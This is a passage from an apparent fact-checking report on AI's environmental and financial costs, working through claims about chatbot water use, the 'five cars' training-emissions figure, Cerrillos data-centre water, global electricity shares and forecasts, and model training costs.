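| Google, median Gemini prompt, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 ml | On-site |

The bottle claim counts both kinds of water, so the fair comparison is with estimates that also count both, which range from 1.3 to 15 ml. Its error ratio is therefore between 33 and about 400. Comparing the bottle with Google's 0.26 ml gives a ratio of almost 2,000, but much of that comes from Google's figure not counting both kinds of water. The drift ratio is 1 if the *Post* counts as the first source, and about 30 if the 2023 paper does.

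Efficiency gains explain only part of the error. Ren calls the change in EcoLogits' estimate broadly consistent with Google's 33-fold reduction in energy per prompt, but that reduction started from about 8 Wh, not 140 Wh. At 8 Wh, a reply would have used about 34 ml of water. If GPT-4 used similar energy, the *Post*'s figure was already about 15 times too high when it appeared.

### Which water should count?

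Li and colleagues argue that a figure without off-site water misses most of the water AI consumes. In their US average, power stations account for 87% of the total. Counting only on-site water can also favour designs that shift water use to power stations. Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, evaporate no water on-site, but they usually need more electricity, and generating it takes water.

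The main objection to the off-site figure is that it includes evaporation from reservoirs and dammed rivers, most of which would continue whether or not a data centre bought the power. Masley calculates that this evaporation makes up about half of the water consumption attributed to US electricity. Without it, he estimates that a reply in Washington State uses about 5.5 ml instead of 47.5 ml. The objection is strong for existing dams, particularly those that also serve irrigation or flood control, but weaker where new demand for electricity leads to a new dam.

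Hydropower affects estimates of withdrawal even more. Li and colleagues use 43.8 litres per kWh for the water that American power stations withdraw, but the figure is 386 litres if it includes water that passes through hydroelectric turbines. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) reviewed 31 studies and found that many do not clearly state their assumptions about hydropower. In a US test case, the differences in design among these studies changed the result about 24-fold.

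On-site water use measures the demand on the town that hosts the data centre, and nearly 80% of Google's is drinking water. The total, which includes water used by power stations, better measures how much water a reply consumes, but that water may come from several river basins, and power stations seldom need drinking water. A company that publishes only the on-site figure should label it as cooling water.

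### 38,000 queries to an almond

In September 2026 Altman said on a podcast that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as producing one California almond. He was quoting from memory and said the number might be wrong, but he also called it "total true water accounting, not just what's running in one data center", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water*.

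The 38,000 figure looks like Altman's 2025 estimate of 0.000085 gallons per query in another form. Tom's Guide's *Should you feel guilty using ChatGPT?* estimates that an almond takes 1.1 gallons of irrigation water, or 3.2 gallons including rainfall and an allowance for pollution. Dividing 3.2 by 0.000085 gives 37,647, which rounds to 38,000. Altman has not confirmed this derivation, but if it is correct, the comparison adds no new evidence about ChatGPT. It would also contradict his description, because it uses the broadest count of water for the almond and the narrowest for the chatbot.

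| Water for one almond | Water for one query | Queries per almond |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1 litres, with rainfall and pollution | 0.32 ml, on-site | 38,000 |
| 4.2 litres, irrigation only | 0.32 ml, on-site | 13,000 |
| 4.2 litres, irrigation only | 1.4 ml, with power stations | 3,000 |
| 4.2 litres, irrigation only | 15 ml, Ren's 2026 estimate | 280 |

Tom's Guide did the calculation in the second row but printed "roughly 11,000". The third row is the most consistent because it uses Altman's energy figure and leaves rain out of both sides of the comparison. PolitiFact rated his claim mostly false. It gave a likely range of 1,000 to 10,000 prompts per almond, according to the summary in Media Bias Fact Check's *Does one California almond use as much water as 38,000 ChatGPT queries?* (2026). That makes Altman's number of queries about 4 to 38 times too high. His broader point still holds, since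 even at Ren's 15 ml per reply, one almond takes as much water as hundreds of replies.

Ren himself told CalMatters that no single number can be verified because the available information is too limited (*Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?*, 2026). Water use depends on the location, the weather, the cooling system, and the length and difficulty of the prompt. The article was published while California's governor was considering two bills on water reporting.

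In the same interview, Altman said that a very large modern data centre uses about as much water as an office building, for "the sinks and the toilets". This can be true if the data centre uses dry coolers. Masanet expects data-centre staff to use about as much water as the same number of office workers. A sealed cooling loop needs water mainly when it is first filled. But many data centres still cool by evaporation, which typically takes far more water. American data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, three times as much as in 2014.

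### A data centre and a town in Chile

The best-known error about a single building appeared in Hao's *Empire of AI*. The first edition said that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, part of greater Santiago, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents. The calculation had three steps:

1. Google's filing gave a maximum of 169 litres a second. Over a year of 31,536,000 seconds, that is 5.33 billion litres.
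2. A government document put residential use in 2019 at 5,097,946 "litres".
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1,045.

The document's figures were in cubic metres, so residents had used 5.10 billion litres and the ratio was 1.045. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, spotted the mistake by dividing the printed figure by the number of residents, which gave less than a fifth of a litre each per day, less than a person needs to drink. The corrected figure gives about 159 litres. Hao confirmed the error in December 2025 and changed the sentence to say that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

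Masley and Hao still disagree about the 169 litres. Masley argues that companies apply for enough water to cover the worst case, with every server running on the hottest day, and then use much less. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission to draw the same maximum but used about 20% of it, 275 million gallons in a year. He therefore expects water use in Cerrillos to be around 1 million gallons a day. That is 1.39 billion litres a year (he mistakenly gives 1.77 billion), which is 27% of what the residents use and less than 3% of what the wider municipal system supplies to about 650,000 people.

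Hao replies that there is no agreed way to estimate how far an unbuilt data centre's water use will fall below the amount its permit allows, and that a permit isn't always the upper limit. In Aragon, Spain, Amazon asked to raise the authorised water use of three existing data centres by 48%.

The corrected sentence accurately states how much water Google asked permission to draw. It is probably much too high as a forecast, because it assumes the data centre would run at its peak rate all year. Masley's estimate is more realistic but depends on a comparison with one other site. The most informative version would give both figures, with a ratio of 1.045 as the limit and roughly 0.2 to 0.3 as a guess at normal use.

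Hao's second correction, from "consume" to "use", concerns the forecast of 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. The forecast comes from the same 2023 paper as the bottle figure. Li and colleagues took 85 to 134 terawatt-hours (billions of kWh) of electricity from the de Vries commentary that popularised 3 Wh per query. They added 10% for overheads, multiplied by the 43.8 litres that US power stations withdraw per kWh, and added a little cooling water. The total is 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres, which equals Hao's range in gallons.

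Power stations return most of that water. The paper's next sentence puts consumption at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, so the word "consume" overstated the forecast by a factor of about 11. The corrected text says "use" and compares the total with the water "withdrawn" in the UK. "Withdraw" would have been clearer than "use", which can mean any of four quantities that Masanet distinguishes.

### A small national share and a quarter of one town's water

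Data centres' direct water use is small on a national scale. CalMatters cites a report that equates 150 billion gallons with a year's use by 4.6 million American households, or about 33,000 gallons each. At that rate, the 17 billion gallons that data centres used directly in 2023 would supply about 520,000 of the country's roughly 130 million households for a year. This comparison helps assess whether chatbots are draining the nation's water, but it does not show whether a particular place can spare the water.

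Researchers can account for local conditions by giving each litre more weight where water is scarce. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) cites a study that found the West and Southwest hold roughly 20% of US servers but account for around 70% of the industry's scarcity-weighted water footprint.

Annual totals also don't show when the water is needed. Evaporative cooling uses the most water on the hottest days, and a water company has to build pipes and treatment plants for that peak. Ren's team estimates that US data centres could need about 0.7 to 1.45 billion gallons a day of additional peak capacity, a range that includes New York City's average daily supply. Dry cooling would reduce demand on local water systems but use more electricity.

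Water use that is negligible nationally can be a large share of a town's supply. Google's data centres in The Dalles used 275 million gallons in a year, only a fifth of what their permit allowed. That would supply about 8,000 households, far too few to affect a national total, but Verma and Tan report that it was nearly a quarter of all the water available in the town. Residents learned this only after the *Oregonian* newspaper forced Google to disclose it through a long court battle.

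## Does training one AI model emit as much carbon as five cars?

The claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes dates from 2019. Luccioni and colleagues found it in 9 of the 100 news articles they examined. The original estimate was for an automated design search, and it was 88 times too high even for that. Training the largest models since then has emitted far more carbon than five cars do in their lifetimes.

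### How five cars came out of the calculation

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the energy used and carbon dioxide emitted in training several language models. They ran each model for up to a day, measured its average power use, and multiplied that by the training time its developers had reported. They multiplied the result by 1.58 to account for data-centre overheads, then by the American average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kWh.

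Most of the results were small. The smaller version of the Transformer, the design today's language models are based on, came to 26 pounds (12 kg). The larger version came to 192 pounds (87 kg), and Google's BERT to 1,438 pounds (652 kg).

The large figure came from a neural architecture search, in which a program tries many candidate designs and keeps the best. Google had used one to look for an improved Transformer. The program tried about 15,000 candidates, dropping most of them early, and ran 979 million training steps in total. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as long as a step of the larger Transformer, which had trained for 300,000 steps in 84 hours on eight chips.

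1. 979 million ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours = 274,120 hours on eight chips.
2. 274,120 hours × 1.515 kilowatts × 1.58 = about 656,000 kWh.
3. 656,000 kWh × 0.954 = about 626,000 pounds, or 284 tonnes.

They put an average car at 126,000 pounds (57 tonnes) over its lifetime, including manufacture and fuel, so the search equalled 4.97 cars.

### From a table to a headline

The paper's first table lists the 626,155 pounds under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", on a line labelled "w/ neural architecture search". Luccioni and colleagues, who include Strubell, say that one of the 2019 paper's authors tweeted the table and that the tweet spread widely. A specialist would have understood the label, but other readers could easily have thought the figure was for training a single model.

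On 6 June 2019 *MIT Technology Review* published an article whose headline began "Training a single AI model can emit as much carbon as five cars", as reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Training of AI models contributes to carbon emissions*. According to Slashdot's summary, *Training a Single AI Model Can Emit As Much Carbon As Five*, the researchers had assessed "several common large AI models" and found that training could emit more than 626,000 pounds. BERT had the highest carbon estimate of those common models, at 1/435 of that figure.

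Later versions dropped more of the context. TechRadar's headline changed "can emit" to "emits". In December 2020, an AI researcher wrote in The Conversation that, by some estimates, training "an AI model" generates the emissions of five cars. *AI's Steep Energy Cost* did better by printing both the 26-pound and 626,155-pound figures, but it called 78,000 pounds "typical", when that figure covered a six-month research project with 4,789 training jobs.

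The claim has a drift ratio of 1 if it refers to the search, but between 435 and 24,000 if it refers to training one model, for which the paper gave emissions of 26 to 1,438 pounds.

### The correction

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated the search from Google's records and arrived at 3.2 tonnes.

| Assumption in 2019 | What Google did | Effect on the estimate |
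|---|---|---|
| Each candidate was the larger Transformer | Used the smaller one | 2.3 times too high |
| Each step processed 32,768 tokens | Processed 4,096 | 8 times too high |
| Nvidia P100 chips | Used its own TPU v2 chips, which do more per watt | 3.3 times too high |
| Overhead of 1.58 | Had an overhead of 1.10 | 1.4 times too high |
| Average American grid | Used a grid in Georgia with similar emissions | Almost none |

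The first two assumptions were wrong about how the search worked. Google had tested candidate models on a small task to save computing time and enlarged only the best ones. Correcting for this reduces the estimate by a factor of 18.7, from 284 tonnes to 15.2. Correcting for the chips and the data centre reduces it by a further factor of almost 5, so the original estimate was 88 times too high.

The second part is not an error in the same sense, because Strubell and colleagues deliberately modelled common chips in an average data centre. Patterson and colleagues calculated that the estimate for that scenario was 18.7 times too high. Even this may slightly overstate the error, because Strubell and colleagues assumed only 189 watts per P100 chip, while Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 271. With the higher wattage, the estimate is about 13 times too high.

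Most of the correction's authors worked at Google, including the people who had run the search. Outsiders can check the size of the candidates in Google's 2019 paper on the search, although Patterson and colleagues concede that the details were scattered across several subsections. Google measured the power draw of its chips itself. *Primer* (2021) puts a later Google search at about 2 tonnes, but it scales that number from Patterson and colleagues' result, so it doesn't independently confirm that result.

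Another row of the 2019 paper's results lists the same search as taking 32,623 hours on a single TPU, compared with 2.2 million chip-hours on the Nvidia hardware. Strubell and colleagues left that row's carbon column blank because Google had not published the chip's power draw. With the 208 watts that Google later measured, and the 2019 paper's own overhead and grid figures, the emissions come to about 4.6 tonnes. The paper uses the TPU row when it discusses the price of the search.

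### The typical model and the largest

Training the largest models soon emitted more than the 284 tonnes in the five-cars comparison. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, or about as much as ten cars, but that training four large Google language models from 2019 and 2020 emitted 5 to 96 tonnes each.

The table below compares later models' emissions with those of Strubell and colleagues' car. The developers' figures come from Luccioni and colleagues and from Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. The second group also estimated GPT-4's emissions. The lower estimate for Grok 4 is from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, and the higher one is from Epoch AI.

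| Model | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Basis | Car lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 552 | Estimate using OpenAI's data | 10 |
| BLOOM, 2022 | 25–50 | Developers' report | 0.4–0.9 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 4,240–18,870 | Outside estimate | 74–330 |
| Gemma family, 2024 | 1,248 | Google's report | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 8,930 | Meta's report | 156 |
| Llama 3 family, 2024 | 11,390 | Meta's report | 199 |
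| Grok 4, 2025 | 72,816–154,000 | Outside estimates | 1,270–2,700 |

The five-cars figure is 31 times too low for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest single training run here for which the developer reported emissions. It is roughly 250 to 540 times too low for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

The Grok 4 estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI assumed 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, based partly on vague public statements from xAI. It multiplied 700 watts per chip by 2.03 for other equipment and 1.2 for overheads, and assumed that average power was three-quarters of the peak, which gives about 310 GWh. Gas turbines supplied most of the electricity, at 0.49 kg of CO2 equivalent per kWh. Newer models are harder to assess because developers now disclose less. Ostrovsky reports, however, that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year.

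The typical model still emits far less than five cars. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimated emissions for the 5,227 models downloaded more than 5,000 times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The total was about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000, or a mean of about 12 tonnes per model. The five-cars figure is about 25 times that mean, or 18 to 41 times across the range of uncertainty.

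The median is probably lower still, because a few huge runs dominate the total. Wang and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is about 14% of that total. They had to fill in a lot of missing information, but where developers had published emissions, about three-quarters of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published figures.

Emissions from training AI models grew despite efficiency gains. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) calculated that better designs, chips and data centres could cut the emissions of training a Transformer-quality model 65-fold. But developers also trained far larger models. Wang and colleagues estimate that annual emissions from training popular open models rose from about 450 tonnes in 2020–2021 to more than 40,000 in 2024–2025.

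Outdated figures from the 2019 paper can also understate training emissions. In December 2025, Schön and colleagues cited the paper to say that training a large model can emit as much as a trans-American flight. The paper had compared training BERT with one passenger's share of the flight's emissions, about 0.9 tonnes. Training Llama 3.1 405B emitted as much as almost 10,000 such passenger trips.

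Cars are still the usual comparison. The *AI Index* reports that Grok 4's emissions exceed the 63 tons an average car emits over its lifetime. This is true but a large understatement, since its own estimate equals the lifetime emissions of more than 1,100 such cars. The 63 tons are also US short tons, converted from Strubell and colleagues' 126,000 pounds, while Meta's figure on the same chart is in metric tonnes. Quartz converted the Grok 4 estimate to roughly 1,000 car lifetimes, and a summary by Stanford HAI (2026) converted it to 17,000 cars driven for one year. The two are compatible, but anyone who drops "for one year" from the second will overstate the emissions about 17-fold.

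In *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, Masley objects to such yardsticks and argues for comparing a model with other products that hundreds of millions of people use. He puts emissions from manufacturing all iPhone 16s at about 12 million tonnes, nearly 80 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The comparison is fair for a model behind a popular chatbot, but less so for one that few people use.

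### One run and the whole programme

The table covers only the training of released models, except for BLOOM's upper figure, which includes more than the electricity for training. "Training a single model is the minimum amount of work you can do," Strubell told *MIT Technology Review*, as quoted by Futurism. According to the 2019 paper, a single training run of one language-processing model emitted 39 pounds, while the whole project that produced the model emitted 78,468 pounds, about 2,000 times as much.

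The ratio is smaller for today's large models because each final run is so big. Morrison and colleagues estimate that the final runs for the Olmo 3 family emitted 647 tonnes and the entire programme 4,251. The rest came from experiments and failed runs (2,757 tonnes), generating training data (675) and manufacturing the hardware (172). The programme therefore emitted 6.6 times as much as the final runs and 15 times the five-cars figure, for models much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

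An architecture search is part of development, and its results can be used in many models. Patterson and colleagues compare it to designing an efficient light bulb on a supercomputer, where nobody would count the emissions from the whole simulation against each bulb. They calculate that the design Google found cut emissions by 48.5 tonnes when the company trained a single chatbot, Meena. That is 15 times what the search emitted.

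Raza and colleagues would extend the count to versions that other people make from an open model. They suggest that such derivatives of Llama 3 could take 0.5 to 3 times as much computing as the original's 7.7 million chip-hours. Their example doesn't support this. Its 146 documented derivatives, at 1 to 500 chip-hours each, total at most 73,000 chip-hours, or less than 1% of the original. Reaching half would take about 7,700 derivatives at 500 chip-hours each. In Wang and colleagues' sample, adapted models account for about 7% of emissions.

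### The local grid and purchased clean power

The same amount of electricity can also produce very different emissions, depending on how it is generated. BLOOM has about as many parameters as GPT-3, but its developers trained it on France's largely nuclear grid and reported less than a tenth of the emissions estimated for GPT-3. The GPT-3 estimate assumes the average carbon intensity of the US grid.

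Accounting rules can make as much difference as geography. Google's search used about 7.5 MWh. In the company's Iowa data centre in 2020, that electricity would have had three possible carbon figures:

- About 3.6 tonnes, using the emissions of the local grid.
- About 0.6 tonnes, after subtracting clean power that Google bought on the same grid in the same hour.
- Zero, if Google matched its use over a whole year with clean power bought anywhere on the continent.

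Counting Google's clean-energy purchases does not affect the correction from 284 to 3.2 tonnes, because they made no difference at the Georgia site when the search ran.

Patterson and colleagues argue that long-term purchases of clean energy pay for new wind and solar farms, so the credit reflects a real reduction in emissions. Strubell and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that renewable capacity is limited, and that the energy used to train a model might be better used to heat a home. Either way, a comparison with cars should use the local-grid figure, because the 57 tonnes for a car include no credits for clean energy bought elsewhere.

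## How much of the world's electricity does AI use?

Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, and those built mainly for AI used roughly 0.6%. Most of the much higher percentages people quote are for a single country, a future year, or all data centres, which also store files, stream video and run websites.

### What each total counts

The 1.7% comes from dividing two figures published by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kWh) in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and the whole world used 28,600 TWh, according to *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

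The 0.6% takes more work. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, by which time AI-focused sites will have tripled their consumption. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, shows conventional sites growing by about 40%. If AI-focused sites used x TWh in 2025, then

3x + 1.4 × (485 − x) = 950

and x is about 170 TWh. Both growth rates are rounded, so anything from 140 to 210 TWh would fit. AI-focused sites are also an imperfect stand-in for AI, because conventional data centres run some AI too.

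Data centres use a larger share of electricity in the United States. They used 176 TWh there in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's total, according to a study by the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported in Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028*. The laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) forecasts that the share will reach 11.8% by 2030. The IEA forecasts that the world will use 33,600 TWh of electricity in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

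*Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026), a guide for regulators, gives the widest count. It attributes about 6% of the world's electricity use in 2024 to all computing, of which data centres are one part.

| What the figure describes | Electricity | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres, world, 2025 | about 170 TWh | 0.6% |
| All data centres, world, 2025 | 485 TWh | 1.7% |
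| All data centres, US, 2023 | 176 TWh | 4.4% |
| All computing, world, 2024 | Not given | 6% |
| AI-focused data centres, world, 2030 forecast | about 510 TWh | 1.5% |
| All data centres, world, 2030 forecast | 950 TWh | 3% |
| All data centres, US, 2030 forecast | Not given | 11.8% |

People often quote a figure for one quantity as if it measured another. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* gives 3% as the forecast share of the world's electricity used by "AI data centres", but the IEA's figure covers all data centres, so the article overstates AI's share by a factor of about 2.

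Writing "energy" instead of "electricity" causes a larger error. The IEA equates 13 exajoules with 3% of the world's final energy consumption, which implies a total of about 430 exajoules. Data centres use 485 TWh, or 1.7 exajoules, which is 0.4% of that total. Saying that they use 1.7% of the world's energy, rather than 1.7% of its electricity, overstates their share about fourfold.

Power and energy are also confused in forecasts. Schön and colleagues cite an estimate from the consultancy McKinsey of 171 to 219 gigawatts (GW) in "total annual electricity demand by 2030". Gigawatts measure power, and drawing that much all year would use 1,500 to 1,900 TWh, far above the IEA's forecast. But if the estimate refers to data centres' capacity, it is consistent with the IEA's forecast as long as they use half to two-thirds of that capacity on average.

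Data centres account for a larger share of the growth in the world's electricity use than of the total. Their use rose by 17% in 2025, or about 70 TWh, which was about 8% of global growth. AI-focused sites probably accounted for most of the rise, because their use grew by 50%. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed more to global growth, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). In the United States, however, researchers expect data centres to account for more than 40% of growth over the next five years, according to Marshall's *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (2026).

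In the podcast *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley complains that reporters give huge totals without context, when anything a whole society does uses a lot of electricity. That is a good reason to state the global share, but that figure is less useful to a grid operator in Ireland, where data centres already used 17% of the country's electricity in 2022.

### How researchers build a total

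Nobody has access to the electricity meters of every data centre, so researchers start from the equipment. Berkeley Lab's model uses data on planned shipments of servers and other hardware. For AI chips, a simple version of such a calculation is

electricity per year = chips in service × rated power per chip × average draw × overhead × 8,760 hours.

The number of chips in service depends on how many chips manufacturers ship and how long owners keep them. Rated power is the maximum power that a chip and its share of the server can draw, and average draw is the average percentage of that maximum they use over the year. Overhead is the additional power that goes to cooling and electrical losses.

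The example below uses invented but realistic numbers. The 1,400 watts per chip is close to what Epoch AI assumed for an Nvidia H100, including its share of the server's power use.

| Input | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped each year | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Years each chip stays in service | 4 | 6 |
| Chips in service | 10 million | 15 million |
| Rated power per chip | 1,400 watts | 1,400 watts |
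| Average draw | 60% | 80% |
| Overhead | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Electricity per year | 88 TWh | 177 TWh |

The second total is twice the first, although only two assumptions differ and outsiders would struggle to rule out either version. Real forecasts have similar ranges. In a 2024 study, Berkeley Lab projected that American data centres would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, so the top of the range was 1.8 times the bottom.

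### The forecasts for 2030

The IEA's latest forecast, from its annual *World Energy Outlook* in November, is that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is slightly more than the 950 TWh the agency forecast in April 2026. The new figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which assumes that governments carry out the policies they have firmly developed, even those not yet in force. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that the main scenarios changed little from the year before. The extra 50 TWh may be partly rounding, and both figures are about 3% of the world's electricity.

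Berkeley Lab's projection of 11.8% for 2030 has a range of 9.5 to 15.3%. The 2024 study projected 6.7 to 12.0% for 2028, so some of the increase reflects two more years of growth.

The American and global forecasts are hard to reconcile. Berkeley Lab's 2024 figures imply that the United States will use about 4,850 TWh of electricity in 2028. Even if that total doesn't grow by 2030, the 11.8% forecast for data centres would be about 570 TWh, or 60% of what the IEA expects data centres to use worldwide. American data centres use a little under 40% of the worldwide total today. Either data centres will grow much faster in the United States than elsewhere, or one of the forecasts is wrong.

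The difference may come from their methods. Berkeley Lab starts from planned equipment purchases. The IEA also considers whether companies can get enough turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips, and thinks shortages have made very fast growth before 2030 less likely. Its forecast of 950 TWh requires growth of about 14% a year, slower than in 2025.

Ordinary chatbot use has little effect on either forecast. The IEA estimates that answering every conventional web search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. The forecast growth depends on heavier uses, such as video generation and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more electricity per request. Meanwhile, electricity per task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Forecasters therefore have to predict the combined effect of two very fast trends,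 the growth of heavier uses and the fall in electricity per task, and a small error in either compounds quickly.

### Why requests to the grid exceed what companies build

Some of the most alarming figures come from adding up planned projects, not all of which will be built. In some of the main growth markets, the data centres now in planning would together need more power than the region's current peak demand, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *World Energy Outlook*.

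Developers often ask several utilities to connect the same project and build wherever they can get power first, so one data centre can appear in several queues. They also tend to ask for more power than they initially need, because they fill a building with servers gradually and don't want to apply again later. Other projects fail for lack of money, equipment or local consent.

Suppose developers request 1 GW, which would supply 8.8 TWh over a year of constant use. If they build half the projects and the servers there draw an average of 60% of the requested power, they consume 2.6 TWh a year, or 30% of the 8.8 TWh.

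Kauf counts 47 GW of projects to power American data centres with on-site gas plants, but satellite images show that land clearing or construction has started on only about a fifth. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of such plants worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States.

The growth is real, even though the queues are inflated. The same satellite tracking found that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months.

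### Do such forecasts always overshoot?

Sceptics of today's forecasts often point to the Internet boom. In 1999 Mark Mills and Peter Huber predicted that computers and the Internet would use half of US electricity within about a decade. Koomey and colleagues showed that this forecast was implausible. About 25 years later, all computing uses about 6% of the world's electricity.

In a 2015 paper, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler repeated part of the mistake. They used growth in data traffic and assumed gains in efficiency to forecast how much electricity devices, networks and data centres would use in 2030. Together, these would use 21% of the world's electricity in the expected case and 51% in the worst. Data centres alone would use about 1,100 TWh in the best case, 3,000 TWh in the expected case and 8,000 TWh in the worst. The IEA's current forecast for data centres is about 1,000 TWh, which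 is close to the best case but about a third of the expected case and an eighth of the worst.

Efficiency had improved much faster than such forecasts assumed. In 2020 Eric Masanet and colleagues, including Koomey, estimated in *Science* that data centres used 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010 (205 TWh, up from 194 TWh) while doing 550% more computing. Servers had become more efficient, new software let one machine do the work of several, and companies had moved from small server rooms to large sites with better cooling.

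This success led to errors in the other direction. *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*, a comparison of Berkeley Lab's studies, shows that the 2016 study predicted flat demand in the United States. That forecast ran only to 2020, and anyone who extended it would have been badly wrong, because American data centres' load tripled in the decade to 2024, according to Berkeley Lab. Worldwide, the IEA's figure of 485 TWh for 2025 is 2.4 times Masanet and colleagues' figure for 2018, although the two used different methods.

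Some of the efficiency gains that kept demand flat could happen only once. If a company moves to a better building and cuts its total electricity use from 2.0 to 1.1 times what its computers use, it saves 45%, but even perfect cooling could then save only 9% of what remains. AI also brought a new kind of work that needed far more powerful chips.

Forecasts are still overshooting, though. In January 2024, news reports carried an IEA graph, reproduced in *Data center ai crypto bitcoin mining electricity report iea*, showing electricity demand rising to more than 1,000 TWh by 2026. Another year of 17% growth would bring data centres to about 570 TWh in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because the graph also counted cryptocurrency mining and 1,000 TWh was near the top of a range that began at 620, though the high figure was the one that made the headlines.

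The American forecasts may also be too high. Marshall puts data centres at roughly 4.5% of US electricity now, barely above the 4.4% reported for 2023. If the two figures are comparable, the share would have to rise by half within about two years to reach the low end of Berkeley Lab's 2024 forecast for 2028. They may not be comparable, because the new study could have revised the figures for earlier years.

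The record gives reason to distrust forecasts that extend one trend in demand or efficiency for a decade or more. It gives less reason to distrust the forecasts for 2030, which are based partly on chip orders and on buildings visible in satellite images. Neither is much help in forecasting demand in 2035. In the high case of the IEA's 2025 report, data centres use around 4.4% of the world's electricity that year, and the agency now thinks that demand after 2030 could exceed its high case.

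### Could AI cut global emissions by 5 to 10%?

Supporters of AI often say it could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10%, or by "up to 10%". The IEA projects that data centres' emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035. A saving of even 5% of today's global emissions would be at least seven times as large, so it matters whether the supporters' figure is right.

The claim comes from a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) that cites only the firm's experience with clients. As Luccioni and colleagues quote it, the claim nevertheless begins "Research shows" and gives 2030 as the date. A second BCG report, commissioned by Google, repeated the number in 2023. It gives more detail about the kinds of project that might reduce emissions, but neither report includes a calculation that converts savings at individual companies into a share of the world's emissions.

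Such a calculation would need to estimate what would have happened without AI, since a factory that uses AI to save energy might have saved some of it anyway. It would also have to subtract rebound effects, in which people do more of an activity because the savings make it cheaper. Luccioni and colleagues point out that accounting standards for avoided emissions already require both steps.

Shortening the range to "10%" gives a drift ratio between 1 and 2, depending on which end of the range the figure is compared with. The error ratio is blank because no measurement is available.

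The closest independent estimate is lower than BCG's and for a later year. The IEA calculates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of final energy consumption, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. The largest barrier in the IEA's survey of energy companies was a lack of digital skills. The IEA's estimate doesn't refute BCG's figure, which is for emissions rather than energy.

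The saving may not reduce total energy use, either. The same IEA report estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. At the low end, AI would still save more energy than the extra growth used, but at the high end the growth could cancel the saving, even before counting the electricity that data centres use.

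## What does it cost to train a leading AI model?

Discussion of what AI models cost centers on two figures. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, supposedly trained a leading model for under $6 million, while OpenAI supposedly spent more than $100 million on GPT-4. Both companies supplied their own figures, which may not cover the same costs. Estimates for GPT-4 alone range from $40 million to $800 million, depending on what they include.

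### One model at five prices

The narrowest figure covers only the computing for the final training run. Wider ones add experiments and failed runs, then the pay of the people who built the model:

development cost = chip-hours of the final run × experiment factor × price per chip-hour + staff + data and other costs

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The experiment factor is the total computing used in development divided by the computing used in the final run. The price per chip-hour can be the rate a cloud company charges or the hourly cost to a company that owns its chips. A company's total spending also covers other models, serving users, and chips for future work.

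Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated several of these quantities for GPT-4.

| What the figure includes | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run, on chips the developer owns | $40 million |
| Final run, at cloud rental prices | about $80 million |
| Hardware for the final run and experiments | $90 million |
| The same, with energy and staff | about $140–190 million |
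| Buying all the hardware for the final run | $800 million |
| OpenAI's total spending | Not a cost of one model |

The second and fourth rows are derived from the study's averages and ranges. Cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as those based on ownership across the models it covered. Hardware made up 47 to 64% of development costs in the four models it examined most closely.

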